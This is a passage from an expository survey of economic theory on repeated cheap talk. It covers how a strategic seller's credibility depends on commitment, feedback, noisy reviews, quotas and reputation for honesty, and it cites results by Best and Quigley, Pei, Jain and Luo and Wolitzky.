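Suppose the buyers know that the seller wants a sale whatever the item's quality, and none of them thinks it might be honest by nature. If they did think so, what the seller can gain would change. Without that possibility, only the fear that future buyers will stop believing it can keep the seller truthful.

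### The commitment payoff is a ceiling

The seller cannot average more than the commitment payoff, 2/3 of a sale per period, however patient it is. Quality is independent from one item to the next, so every buyer starts from the prior of 1/3. She may learn from the record how often the seller lies, but her possible posteriors must still average to 1/3. The concave envelope from the one-shot problem therefore limits expected sales to 2/3 in each period. The seller's long-run payoff is a weighted average over periods, and the discount factor affects only the weights.

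Jain (2026) proves in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* that the same limit holds for states that persist, as long as the first one is drawn from the long-run probabilities. Receivers then start some periods more optimistic than others, but their starting beliefs also average to the long-run probability. Because the envelope is concave, this variation cannot help the sender. For example, if half of the seller's buyers started at a belief of 2/3 and half at 0, it could sell at most 1 in half of the periods and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1/2, which is less than 2/3.

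The ceiling depends on receivers being short-lived and updating correctly. A buyer who wrongly took every "good" at face value would buy everything. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, point to work by Margaria and Smolin on a long-lived receiver, where the threat of silence lets the sender extract far more than it could with full commitment and a short-lived receiver.

### Lies that gain nothing

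A patient seller can earn more than zero. Suppose buyers believe it until it calls a bad item good, and never believe it again. This permanent disbelief is an equilibrium because it repeats babbling in every period. An honest seller earns 1/3 per period. A lie earns 1 now but forfeits 1/3 in every later period, a loss worth δ/(3(1 − δ)) today, where δ is the discount factor. The seller gains nothing by lying if this loss is at least 1, which means δ is at least 3/4.

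Under the best committed rule, the seller calls half of its bad items good. Buyers could not hold even a more patient seller to this rule by punishing it only when it goes further. Best and Quigley show why, using the example of a construction firm that seeks planning permission from a succession of one-term mayors. The numbers are the same as the online seller's.

When the seller has a bad item, it is supposed to toss a coin and lie only on heads. Nobody else sees the coin, so the seller will follow it only if lying and telling the truth are equally good for it. A lie brings a sale today, so it must reduce future sales by exactly as much. Suppose the coin happens to come up tails every time. The seller then never sells a bad item, so its average payoff is at most 1/3. But it was indifferent at every toss, so the run of tails cannot have lowered its payoff, and its expected payoff must also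 be at most 1/3.

Pei gives a version of this argument that covers every equilibrium, and attributes the underlying result to Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin. At some points in the game, the buyer may refuse whatever she hears, and the seller earns nothing. At all other points, some message would persuade her. Because her posteriors average to a prior below 1/2, some other message must lead her to refuse, and the seller must sometimes send it when the item is bad. If the seller instead sent this message for every bad item and otherwise behaved as before, its payoff would not fall, because it was already willing to send the message. But it would then sell only good items, and so earn at most μ per period. Its equilibrium payoff therefore cannot exceed μ, however patient it is.

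For any prior μ below one half, a sender that can commit to a rule gets 2μ per period, while a patient sender that can't commit gets at most μ. Without commitment, the online seller's limit is 1/3 of a sale per period instead of 2/3.

The seller loses the missing half in what Best and Quigley call trust cycles. Suppose a very patient seller lies about half of its bad items, and buyers disbelieve it for three periods after each lie. A lie gains one sale but forfeits three periods worth 1/3 of a sale each, so the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. While buyers trust it, it makes two sales every three periods on average, one of them through a lie. An average cycle therefore has three periods with two sales and three periods with none, or 1/3 of a sale per period.

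| Share of bad items called good | Sales per period while buyers trust the seller | Share of periods in which they do | Seller's overall average | Buyers' overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The seller earns the same in every row, while the buyers lose their entire surplus as lying increases. So a seller that has settled into lying has little incentive to move to the honest equilibrium. Best and Quigley conclude that attempts at persuasion should not be encouraged where repeated talk is the only source of credibility.

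### Which rules can patience support?

The same reasoning applies to any number of states and messages. If a sender mixes between several messages in some state, it must be indifferent between them, so future losses have to drag the more profitable ones down to the level of the worst. Best and Quigley prove that the payoff from a signalling rule without commitment is at most

Σ over ω of μ(ω) × (the lowest payoff from any message the rule uses in state ω)

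and that a sufficiently patient sender can reach the highest value of this expression when later receivers see every past state and message. This is perfect monitoring. A committed sender earns the average over the messages in each state instead of the minimum. In one-shot cheap talk, the sender is held to the lowest payoff from any message in any state.

We can apply these three ways of valuing a rule to the best committed rules of the seller and of Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank, which gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform and 1 if he passes the first.

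| | Online seller | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (average in each state) | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Patience and perfect monitoring (minimum in each state) | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| One-shot cheap talk (minimum over all messages) | 0 | 1 |

By being patient, the seller gets half of the gain that commitment would bring, and the think tank gets three quarters. The think tank gets a larger share because even the message that benefits it less gets a reform passed.

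A minimum equals an average only if all the numbers are the same, which leads to Best and Quigley's main theorem on full public histories. Leaving aside coincidences in which two different messages give the sender the same payoff, a patient sender can match the commitment payoff if and only if monitoring is perfect and the best committed rule assigns a single message to each state. Any departure from the rule is then visible, so the threat of punishment is enough and nobody has to carry it out.

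Suppose that buyers order in bulk and that a buyer with belief p orders p² cases. A seller that reveals nothing sells 1/9 of a case per period. A seller that always tells the truth sells a full case whenever quality is good, or 1/3 of a case on average, and no rule sells more. In one-shot cheap talk the seller still sells only 1/9 of a case, because it would always send whichever message produced the largest order. With perfect monitoring and a discount factor of at least 9/11, it can sustain truth-telling and earn as much as it could with commitment.

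Such cases require receivers whose response varies finely with their belief. When buyers can only accept or refuse, a truthful seller could normally tell a few lies without losing a sale, so truth-telling is not its best committed rule. Best and Quigley observe that most of the persuasion literature studies problems where the best committed rule involves some dishonesty, and in those problems patience alone cannot achieve the payoff that commitment would.

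Nobody can check a private coin toss, so Best and Quigley propose a toss that buyers can check afterwards. In each period the seller shakes a coin under a cup, peeks at it and leaves it on the table. The buyer hears the seller's message, decides, and only then lifts the cup and records how the coin fell. The seller may call a bad item good on heads but not on tails. Later buyers can tell a permitted lie from a forbidden one, so they never have to punish a permitted lie, and a patient seller earns the full 2/3. The digital equivalent is a cryptographic commitment scheme, which fixes a hidden value and reveals it later.

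The buyers in this example would be better off without the cup if the alternative were the honest equilibrium, where they gain an average of 1/3 per period. The cup makes it easier to verify that the seller is following its rule, but that rule leaves the buyers no surplus.

### When reviews are sometimes wrong

Real buyers learn about past items from reviews, and reviewers make mistakes. Best and Quigley assume each review is correct with probability q > 1/2. A bad review of an item the seller called good could now mean the seller lied or the reviewer was wrong.

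Let F be the value of the future sales that the seller loses after such a review. If it lies about a bad item, it gains 1 and expects to lose qF, so F must be at least 1/q to deter it. A larger loss would serve no purpose. An honest seller also suffers this loss whenever a good item gets a mistaken bad review, which happens with probability 1 − q. A good item is therefore worth 1 − (1 − q)/q to it instead of 1. Bad items earn it nothing and a third of its items are good, so its average payoff is

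(1/3) × [1 − (1 − q)/q] = (2q − 1)/(3q)

| Probability that a review is correct (q) | Loss after a bad review (1/q) | Net value of a good item | Seller's average payoff | Share of the commitment payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.296 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 33% |

As before, lying about some of the bad items would hurt the buyers without changing the seller's payoff. When q falls to 1/2, reviews contain no information and the payoff is zero.

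If q is 0.75, buyers trust a very patient honest seller for an average of 12 periods before a mistaken review sets off about six periods of disbelief. In this equilibrium, everybody knows that the seller told the truth and the reviewer made a mistake. Buyers still ignore the seller during those six periods because it calls everything good, and it calls everything good because they ignore it. If buyers forgave the seller after a bad review, it would lose nothing by lying the next time.

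Judging the seller on a hundred reviews at once averages out the mistakes when everybody is long-lived and patient. Best and Quigley explain, drawing on a 1994 result by Fudenberg and Levine, that this fails with short-lived buyers who see the full record. A test over many reviews always leaves moments when one more bad review makes no difference, for example when the seller has already failed. A buyer who sees such a moment expects a lie and refuses to buy. To be believed in every period, the seller has to risk a loss of 1/q in every period, so mistaken reviews hurt it as much as if each review were judged separately. Coarse ratings can soften this problem by hiding those moments from the buyers.

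The coin and cup also help when reviews are noisy, because buyers can ignore any bad review that follows a toss of heads. The seller can then tell its permitted lies without risking punishment, and buyers mistakenly punish it only half as often. When q is 0.9, this raises the seller's average payoff from 0.30 to about 0.65.

### Talk without feedback

*Goodwill in communication* (Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) studies an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker. She never learns whether the advice was good, and the expert never sees how far she followed it, so their only shared record is the list of past messages. Because her actions cannot affect what the expert tells her later, even a long-lived decision-maker has reason to act as a short-lived one would.

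Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that this relationship is equivalent to a single round of cheap talk in which the expert can also burn money, which means destroying some of its own payoff, up to a cap, when it sends a message. In the repeated relationship, the expert does this by sending a message that loses it goodwill, and it cannot give up more than its future influence is worth. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps the expert but can never restore commitment without feedback.

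The online seller gains nothing in this setting. Let V* be the highest value it could have at any point in any equilibrium. At that point, at least one of the messages it uses leaves the buyer with a belief of 1/3 or less. Sending that message earns the seller nothing today and at most δV* from the future. Because the seller's payoff doesn't depend on quality and nobody will ever learn the quality, all the messages it uses must be worth the same to it. So V* is at most δV*, and since δ is below 1, V* must be zero.

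### Message quotas

Jain studies almost the same situation but concludes the opposite. A sender that wants the same thing in every state, as the online seller does, can earn the full commitment payoff without any feedback.

Jain's method gives each message a quota. Suppose the receiver accepts exactly 200 "good" messages and 100 "bad" ones in each block of 300 periods. Once the seller has used up its quota for one message, she treats any further use of it as the other message. She therefore buys exactly 200 items per block, whatever the seller says. Lying more often can change which items the seller sells, but not how many. Since the seller doesn't care which items it sells, it is willing to call all the good ones good and fill the rest of the "good" quota with bad ones, as the best committed rule requires.

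The sender's payoff depends on the size of the quotas. In the think tank example, which Jain also uses, equal quotas for the two reforms lead to truthful recommendations and a payoff of 3/2. If the think tank may recommend the second reform two thirds of the time, it earns 5/3, the commitment payoff.

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) examine a one-shot version of the same restriction. Outsiders can often see the distribution of a university's grades or a credit rating agency's scores, but they cannot check how either arrives at an individual result. Lin and Liu call a signalling rule credible if the sender cannot gain by switching to another rule that produces the same distribution of messages.

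In one of Lin and Liu's examples, 30% of a dealer's cars are good, and a buyer will purchase only if she is at least 50% sure that the car is good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. The best rule it could commit to passes all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, so 60% of cars pass and it earns 1.2 per car. But it could secretly fail every good car and pass that many more bad ones. The pass rate would still be 60%, so the dealer would sell as many cars as before, but it would also keep the good ones and earn 1.5 per car. Lin and Liu show that no informative rule is credible in this example, so the dealer sells no cars.

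A school that grades its students has the opposite incentive. Its payoff is 2 for placing a strong student in a job and 1 for placing a weak one, and employers want only strong students. Swapping their grades would lower the school's payoff by placing more weak students and fewer strong ones, so its best committed rule is credible. In general, a rule is credible if no chain of swaps between states and actions would raise the sender's total payoff. If the sender wants the same thing in every state, swaps don't change its total payoff, so every rule is credible.

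Jain shows that quotas can create this restriction through repeated play, without anyone imposing it. When states are independent, repeated talk in his model can support exactly the payoffs of credible rules and mixtures of them. When states persist, the receiver can run further tests, such as counting pairs of successive messages, and these can support some outcomes that quotas on single messages cannot.

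### Two definitions of equilibrium

The results of Jain and Kuvalekar and colleagues are compatible because they use different definitions of equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every action, after every possible history, must be a best response given the player's current beliefs. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that no sufficiently patient player could raise her average payoff by more than some tiny amount, so a player can occasionally make a choice that isn't a best response.

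Quotas need this allowance. If the seller tosses a fair coin for every bad item, the number of "good" messages in a block of 300 will typically miss 200 by six or seven, and the receiver will have to override about 2% of the messages. In a block of 30,000, she will have to override only about 0.2%. She loses nothing by treating a surplus "good" as "bad", because at a belief of 1/2 she is indifferent. But when the seller has sent too many "bad" messages, the receiver has to buy items that she knows are bad and lose 1 on each. Jain acknowledges that these choices are not best responses and that the quotas would stop working if the receiver always chose what was best for her at the time.

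### Do quotas work on short-lived receivers?

A single receiver who takes part in all 300 periods of a block makes about three of these bad purchases on average, so she loses about 0.01 per period. A short-lived buyer who made one of them would lose 1 on her only decision. She gets no share of any benefit the quota brings to other buyers, so she refuses.

Buyers could still enforce the other half of the scheme, the limit of 200 on "good", since they lose nothing by refusing an item when they are indifferent, but that is not enough. The count restarts with each block, so what the seller says in the last period of a block has no later consequences, and the buyer ignores it as he would a one-shot seller. In the period before that, the seller knows that it will sell nothing in the last one, so it has no reason to save a "good" for later, and that buyer ignores it too. The same reasoning applies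 to every earlier period in the block, so the seller makes no sales. Carrying penalties over into the next block doesn't help, because the earlier argument that V* is zero then applies.

Best and Quigley raise a related objection to budgets of "buy" messages. A seller that discounts the future even slightly would spend its whole budget on the first buyers, whatever the quality of their items. Buyers would expect this and ignore the messages, even if the record were hidden from them.

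Quotas can work on short-lived receivers if they all decide at the same time and can see the totals first. Best and Quigley mention simultaneous receivers as another setting in which a sender can lie at a verifiable rate. Suppose the seller lists 300 items at once for 300 buyers, about 100 of the items are good, and each buyer can see how many the seller calls good. The buyers believe the labels if that number is exactly 199 and ignore them otherwise. The seller makes 199 sales by calling any 199 items good, so it is willing to include all the good ones. A buyer who sees "good" then thinks the probability that her item is good is just above 1/2, so buying is in her interest. The seller sells about 0.66 items per buyer, almost the commitment payoff, and it doesn't need to be patient, because the scheme works even if it trades only once.

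## How does doubt about the sender's honesty change what it can gain?

A patient online seller with known motives makes at most 1/3 of a sale per period, half of what it would make with commitment, because buyers are certain that it will lie whenever lying is profitable. Suppose instead that buyers see a 1% chance that the seller is what economists call a commitment type, which here means a seller that calls every good item good and 45% of the bad ones good, whatever has happened before. The seller is actually the ordinary, strategic kind, but it can behave as the commitment type would. Its reputation is the probability buyers assign to its being the commitment type.

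A buyer who was sure she faced the commitment type would buy after "good", because its 45% lying rate is below the 50% limit. A seller with that reputation would therefore sell 0.633 items per period.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a patient player can secure roughly this payoff in a broad class of games. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, apply the result to a sender like the online seller. For any initial reputation above zero and any margin ε, there is a discount factor above which the strategic seller earns between 0.633 − ε and 2/3 + ε in every equilibrium. Permanent babbling is always an equilibrium when the seller's motives are known, but slight doubt about them rules it out if the seller is patient enough. The lower limit approaches 2/3 as the commitment type's lying rate approaches 50%.

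### Why buyers come round

The seller can always choose to lie at the commitment type's rate. After each message, once the item's quality is known, Bayes' rule multiplies the seller's reputation by

(probability that the commitment type would have sent this message) / (probability that buyers gave to this message)

Buyers refuse an item called good only if they expect the seller to lie about at least half of its bad items. If it actually lies about 45% of them, the buyers' forecast is wrong, and the record gradually corrects it. For each bad item, the logarithm of the reputation then rises on average by at least

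0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) ≈ 0.005

While buyers trust the seller, the average change in the logarithm is never negative. The logarithm starts at ln 0.01, or about −4.6, and cannot go above zero because a probability cannot exceed 1. So the imitating seller meets at most 4.6/0.005, or about 920, bad items on average while buyers distrust it. Since two items in three are bad, buyers distrust it in at most about 1,380 periods on average.

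A patient enough seller loses little from these periods. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it is sure of at least 0.62 even if they all come at the start. With 0.999, the same calculation gives a guarantee of only 0.16, less than an honest seller earns when buyers trust it. The initial doubt matters much less than patience, because the number of these periods grows only logarithmically as the initial reputation falls. Cutting that reputation from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 690 periods.

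| Commitment type's lying rate | Imitator's sales per period while buyers trust it | Upper limit on average periods of distrust (initial reputation 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.500 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.600 | 340 |
| 45% | 0.633 | 1,380 |
| 49% | 0.660 | 34,500 |

A patient seller does not benefit if buyers merely suspect that it might always be honest. Pei points out that its payoff still cannot exceed μ, here 1/3, if every commitment type follows a deterministic rule. The seller's first lie would reveal that it is strategic, and play would continue as if buyers had known its motives from the start. The lie would gain it only one extra sale, which is worth almost nothing to a patient seller. To earn more than 1/3, the seller needs buyers to think it might be a type that lies only some of the time.

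### Building trust and spending it

Fudenberg and Levine's argument limits the seller's payoff but does not describe how the seller behaves. In equilibrium, the strategic seller cannot imitate the commitment type forever. If buyers expected it to, its messages would tell them nothing about its type, so a lie would not hurt its reputation and the seller would lie about everything.

Mathevet and colleagues use both proof and computation to describe the equilibrium that is best for the seller. In this equilibrium, the strategic seller always calls good items good and lies about bad ones more often than the commitment type does. Admitting that an item is bad therefore raises the seller's reputation, and lying lowers it. The seller chooses between the two based on which of three ranges its reputation is in.

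At very high reputations, the seller lies about every bad item and buyers still believe it. Suppose the commitment type's lying rate is 25% and the seller's reputation is 0.8. Buyers then expect a lie about 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% of bad items, which is low enough for them to buy. The seller spends its reputation this way only when the reputation is already worth a great deal. In this range only the commitment type ever admits to a bad item, so a single admission would raise the seller's reputation to 1. Buyers would then be certain about it, would put every later lie down to the commitment type's usual 25%, and would buy everything it called good. The seller gives up this opportunity only if its value, meaning its average payoff from now on, is at least

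[δ − μ(2δ − 1)] / (1 − δμ)

With μ = 1/3 and a discount factor of 0.98, this is about 0.98 sales per period.

At intermediate reputations, the seller randomises between lying and admitting the truth, and buyers strictly prefer to follow its advice. The seller is willing to randomise only if it expects an admission to bring as much in future sales as a lie brings now. The change in reputation provides this reward by making the seller's value after an admission higher than its value after a lie by (1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.02 when δ is 0.98. Nobody has to punish the seller, because play continues with the best equilibrium for its new reputation after either message.

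At low reputations, a better reputation is worth too little to offset the immediate sale gained by lying. The players must therefore follow a lie with an equilibrium that is worse for the seller than the best one its new reputation allows, which wastes sales just as the periods of disbelief in a trust cycle do. The seller lies as often as buyers will tolerate. If its reputation is β and the commitment type lies at rate b, the seller lies at rate (1/2 − βb)/(1 − β), so buyers expect an overall lying rate of exactly one half.

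This formula rises with β, so a seller with little reputation invests more in reputation than one with somewhat more. In the computations, this pattern nearly always holds at intermediate reputations too. The seller's best payoff also rises with its reputation in the computations, for priors from 0.1 to 0.45 and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. Mathevet and colleagues have no general proof of this and assume it in their theorems.

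### Why the seller can now earn more than 1/3

When buyers know the seller's motives, a seller that is willing to randomise could admit to every bad item without lowering its payoff, so it can earn at most 1/3. When buyers are unsure whether the seller is honest, it is willing to admit to every bad item only until its reputation is very high. It then strictly prefers to lie, and everything it earns above 1/3 comes from the bad items it sells while its reputation is that high.

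Let V be the seller's value at its present reputation and V′ its value after one more admission. While it is willing to admit to bad items and buyers follow its advice,

V = μ[(1 − δ) + δV] + (1 − μ)δV′

The first term covers good items, which sell and leave the reputation unchanged. The second covers bad items, which the seller admits to and does not sell. Rearranging gives

V′ − μ = [(1 − μδ) / ((1 − μ)δ)] × (V − μ)

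When μ is 1/3 and δ is 0.95, the multiplier is about 1.08. The part of the seller's value above 1/3 must therefore grow by about 8% with each admission, so it is small if the seller is many admissions away from a very high reputation.

For this reason, a seller may gain little by imitating a type too close to the ideal. If the commitment type lies 49% of the time, buyers can hardly tell it from a strategic seller that lies half the time. An admission then multiplies the seller's reputation by at most 0.51/0.5 = 1.02. A seller that starts at 0.2 needs at least 81 admissions to reach 0.98, the lowest reputation at which buyers would tolerate certain lying by the strategic seller. Since 1.08^81 is more than 450, the seller's value at the start can exceed 1/3 by only about 0.001. If the commitment type lies 25% of the time, an admission can multiply the reputation by as much as 1.5, and three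 may be enough to reach the corresponding level of 2/3.

Mathevet and colleagues prove that, for any fixed discount factor, however high, if the commitment type's lying rate is close enough to the best committed rate, the seller earns hardly more than it would with known motives, except at extremely high reputations. In their computations with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, a seller at any reputation up to 0.85 does better imitating a type that lies 20% of the time than one that lies 30% of the time. At discount factors very close to 1, the more dishonest type is the better one to imitate, as Fudenberg and Levine's result would suggest. That result applies to a given commitment type, and how patient the seller must be depends on the type.

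Suppose the seller can begin by announcing which of several commitment types it is. The strategic seller will announce more profitable types more often, but this makes buyers more suspicious of those announcements. In equilibrium, announcing a more profitable type gives the seller a starting reputation just low enough to make all the announcements equally attractive.

As the discount factor approaches 1, the intermediate range expands to cover almost all reputations. Mathevet and colleagues show that if the seller's lying rate rises with its reputation, this rate approaches the best committed rate of 50%, whichever commitment type buyers have in mind. In the computations for patient sellers, the lying rate nearly always rises this way. The seller's payoff, however, depends on the commitment type. It is about 0.65 if that type lies 45% of the time and about 0.58 if it lies 25% of the time.

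These figures are calculated from how often the seller could lie while holding its reputation steady. If buyers expect the strategic type to lie 50% of the time and the commitment type 45%, that rate is 47.5%, because a record with that share of lies is equally likely under both types. If the commitment type lies 25% of the time, the rate is about 37%. The seller is indifferent between lying and admitting at intermediate reputations, so holding its reputation steady earns it the same as its equilibrium behaviour. In the first case, it earns 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.475 = 0.65.

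### Reputations run out

The idea that a dishonest adviser first builds trust and then exploits it dates back at least to a 1985 model by Joel Sobel. In that model, the adviser is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy whose interests are sharply opposed to the receiver's. The enemy behaves like a friend until deceiving the receiver will gain him the most.

Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended this in 1992 to a financial journalist whose information is sometimes wrong. A false report may be an honest mistake, so a dishonest journalist can mislead the market repeatedly without losing all his credibility. As Mathevet and colleagues point out, his interests conflict with his readers' whatever he learns, because he profits by trading against the false impression he creates. The online seller, by contrast, wants buyers to know the truth about good items.

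Doubt can also destroy communication. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, a good adviser shares the receiver's preferences, while a bad one wants the same action whatever the facts. The good adviser tries so hard not to look like the bad one that neither conveys any information.

A strategic seller's reputation does not last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under imperfect monitoring, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium of the one-period game if the player's type were known. The online seller's buyers see every past message and state, but Cripps and colleagues note that the result also covers such perfect monitoring if the commitment type randomises.

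The reasoning is that beliefs about the seller's type must eventually settle. After that, one more message hardly changes them, so a lie does little harm to the seller's reputation, and the seller has reason to lie more often than the commitment type would. The extra lies accumulate in the record and reveal that the seller is strategic. If the strategic seller lies about half of its bad items, its reputation falls from 50% to 1% in roughly 1,400 periods when the commitment type lies about 45% of its bad items, and in only about 50 periods when the commitment type lies about 25%.

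This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the average payoff from the start of the game. A more patient seller gives more weight to later periods, but its reputation also stays useful for longer. For any given discount factor, however, the buyers eventually learn that the seller is strategic, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which the seller's motives are known. Cripps and colleagues point out that buyers may therefore care about their place in the sequence. An outside observer who does not know how long a relationship has lasted may also learn more from its long-run behaviour than from the payoff at the start.

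Reputations can last if something keeps renewing the doubt. Cripps and colleagues mention models in which the long-lived player's type changes at random over time, as it might when a firm changes hands. Buyers then never become certain whom they face.

### Private costs of lying

Few real senders may follow a fixed lying rate regardless of their interests, so Pei assumes that every type is strategic but that types differ in how much they dislike lying. The seller gains 1 from a sale and loses c whenever it describes an item falsely. Only the seller knows c. At first, every possible value of c is below 1, so everybody knows that the seller would lie about a bad item if a sale depended on it.

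Let c₁ be the highest cost that buyers consider possible. Pei proves that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the highest equilibrium payoff of a seller with cost c, after deducting its lying costs, approaches

μ × [1 + (c₁ − c) / (2μ + c₁(1 − 2μ))]

With a prior of 1/3, this simplifies to 1/3 + (c₁ − c)/(2 + c₁). A seller with no lying cost (c = 0) can earn up to 0.38 if c₁ is 0.1, 0.53 if it is 0.5 and 0.64 if it is 0.9. As c₁ approaches 1, every type can earn close to its own commitment payoff, which is 2/3 for the seller with no lying cost. The probability of the highest-cost type does not affect these limits, because a patient seller can take as long as it needs to build a reputation for behaving like that type.

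The highest-cost type can earn no more than 1/3, since there is no more trustworthy type for it to imitate. This also limits what the other types can earn, because the highest-cost type must not want to copy them. Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and the seller has no lying cost. In that seller's best equilibrium, buyers trust it in 80% of periods, weighted by the discount factor. In those periods it lies about half of its bad items and earns 2/3. In the other 20% it calls everything good, nobody believes it, and it earns nothing, so its average is 0.53. A seller with a cost of 0.5 that copied this would earn 0.5 per period while buyers trusted it and lose 0.33 per period otherwise, because it would still incur the lying cost without making any sales. Its average would be exactly 1/3, so it gains nothing by copying.

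In Pei's equilibrium, buyers begin by believing the seller. Both types lie about some bad items and admit to others, and the higher-cost type admits to them slightly more often. This first phase ends when the seller has either admitted to bad items often enough that buyers are certain it is the higher-cost type, or lied so often that they stop tolerating lies. Afterwards, the seller is honest and buyers believe it in some periods, and in the others it calls everything good and they ignore it. The lower-cost type earns its extra profit in the first phase, which lasts longer when the seller is more patient.

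This equilibrium is one of many, so Pei's theorem gives the most a seller can gain, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's lower limit holds in every equilibrium. Pei calls the result a proof of concept because constructing such equilibria in more general games is intractable.

### When a very honest type gets in the way

Once the cost of lying exceeds 1, the value of a sale, the seller does not always benefit if buyers think its cost could be even higher. Pei uses the term "ethical types" for sellers with a cost of at least 1, because they would rather lose a sale than lie to make one.

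If the seller can also send a cheap-talk message in the first period, an ethical type can use it to identify itself and be honest from then on. The other types then play the equilibrium described above, with c₁ replaced by the highest cost below 1. Neither group has a reason to pose as the other.

If the seller can only label items good or bad, the two groups affect each other. Let c* be the lowest cost among the ethical types and c₁ the highest. Pei shows that a patient seller with a cost below 1 can come close to its commitment payoff if and only if

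c₁(c* − 1) ≤ 2

If the only ethical type has a cost of 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the condition holds. Adding a second ethical type with a cost of 5 raises the product to 2.5. No seller with a cost below 1 can then reach its commitment payoff, even if the new type is extremely unlikely.

An unscrupulous seller gets more than 1/3 only by lying while buyers think it may be a more honest type, and this requires the more honest type to lie sometimes too. Each believed lie leaves the ethical seller with a cost of 1.5 worse off by 0.5, so it will lie only if it would otherwise lose trust. But it can instead copy the type with a cost of 5, which is so averse to lying that it must lie rarely in equilibrium. With this option, the seller with a cost of 1.5 insists on a higher payoff and lies less often, which makes it harder for the unscrupulous seller to lie and still pass as a more honest type.

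### When receivers never learn the past states

In all of these cases, buyers learn whether past descriptions were true. But buyers often see only what the seller said. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies what a reputation is worth when past messages are public but past states are hidden.

The commitment type that calls all good items and 45% of bad ones good typically says "good" about 190 of 300 items. A seller that says "good" at random 63% of the time, without looking at the item, leaves the same record. Only the first seller's advice is worth following, but buyers can't tell the two apart, because they learn how often the seller says "good" and not whether those items were good. Fudenberg and Levine's lower limit still holds, but it is of no use here because it allows for any response by the buyers that is consistent with the record, including refusing everything.

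The buyers can still reason about what the seller would want to do. Luo and Wolitzky call a rule confound-defeating if it is strictly better for the sender than every other rule that sends each message equally often. In the simplest case, write γ(ω, m) for the probability that state ω occurs and the sender sends message m, and u(ω, m) for the sender's payoff given how receivers respond. The rule must be the only solution to

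maximise Σ over ω and m of γ(ω, m) u(ω, m)

subject to each state having its prior probability and each message its observed frequency. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories to several shops. The condition must hold for every response by receivers that is consistent with the message frequencies.

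Luo and Wolitzky prove that if receivers think a commitment type with such a rule is possible, and no other commitment type they consider possible would send messages with the same frequencies, a sufficiently patient sender earns at least the payoff from that rule in every equilibrium. The sender can imitate the commitment type until receivers correctly predict how often it sends each message. Receivers then conclude that the sender is either the commitment type or a strategic sender matching those frequencies. A strategic sender would use the same rule, because under any other rule with those frequencies it could gain by rearranging its messages between states undetected. The receivers therefore respond as they would to the commitment type.

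The guarantee is weaker if another possible commitment type, such as one that labels items at random, leaves the same record as the intended type. How much weaker depends on how likely receivers think the intended type is, relative to the types they might confuse it with.

### What a small lying cost adds

The online seller does not meet the condition as it stands, because it does not care which items it sells. Buyers therefore have no reason to think it labels the items correctly.

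This changes if the seller loses a little whenever a label is false, including when it calls a good item bad. If 100 of its 300 items are good and it labels 190 "good", only 90 labels need to be false. Assigning the same labels at random would make about 163 false, since it would mislabel about 127 bad items and 37 good ones. The seller therefore strictly prefers to call every good item good and use the remaining 90 "good" labels on bad items, though the loss hardly affects how often it wants to say "good".

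Luo and Wolitzky put a weight ε on the lying cost and 1 − ε on the sender's original payoff. If the largest lying cost is 1, a sufficiently patient sender is sure of nearly

(1 − ε) × (payoff of the imitated rule) − ε

With ε = 0.01 and the 45% type, this is about 0.62 (0.99 × 0.633 − 0.01). Without the lying cost or the doubt about its type, the same seller earns nothing in Kuvalekar and colleagues' model of talk without feedback. Luo and Wolitzky suggest that a sender might create the lying cost by publicly committing to pay a small amount for each false message. This would require much less commitment than fixing a whole signalling rule.

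A difference in payoffs helps only if it favors the right arrangement. Luo and Wolitzky illustrate this with a country that wants to deter attacks by fighting only when it detects one. Potential attackers know how often it has fought, but not what it had detected. Suppose its detector is right 95% of the time and its payoff from undisturbed peace is 1. If fighting lowers its payoff by 0.3 after it detects an attack and by 0.8 after it detects none, a sufficiently patient country can secure about 0.95, however small the initial chance that it is the commitment type. If fighting after detecting nothing lowers its payoff by only 0.2, the country would rather fight in those periods instead, and nobody could tell. Attackers expect this and are not deterred. When the chance of the commitment type is small, even a very patient country then earns only about 0.34.

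A small lying cost can support a signalling rule only if the states and messages can be ordered so that higher states never lead to lower messages. The seller's rule satisfies this condition because good items always get "good" and only bad items get both labels. Any rule without randomness also satisfies it. A rule that sometimes sends each of two messages in each of two states does not, because swapping some of the messages between the states would reduce lying costs. Luo and Wolitzky give an example in which the best committed rule has this form. The receiver's belief starts at 1/2, and the sender succeeds only if it moves to exactly 1/3 or 2/3, which requires sending both messages in both states.

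Luo and Wolitzky also return to Morris's model, in which communication was useless because the good adviser feared looking biased. If lying slightly lowers the adviser's payoff, and receivers think the adviser might be a type that always follows the best rule it could commit to, then a patient adviser in the infinitely repeated game can secure the payoff it would get from committing to that rule.

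## Does a fuller record protect the receivers?

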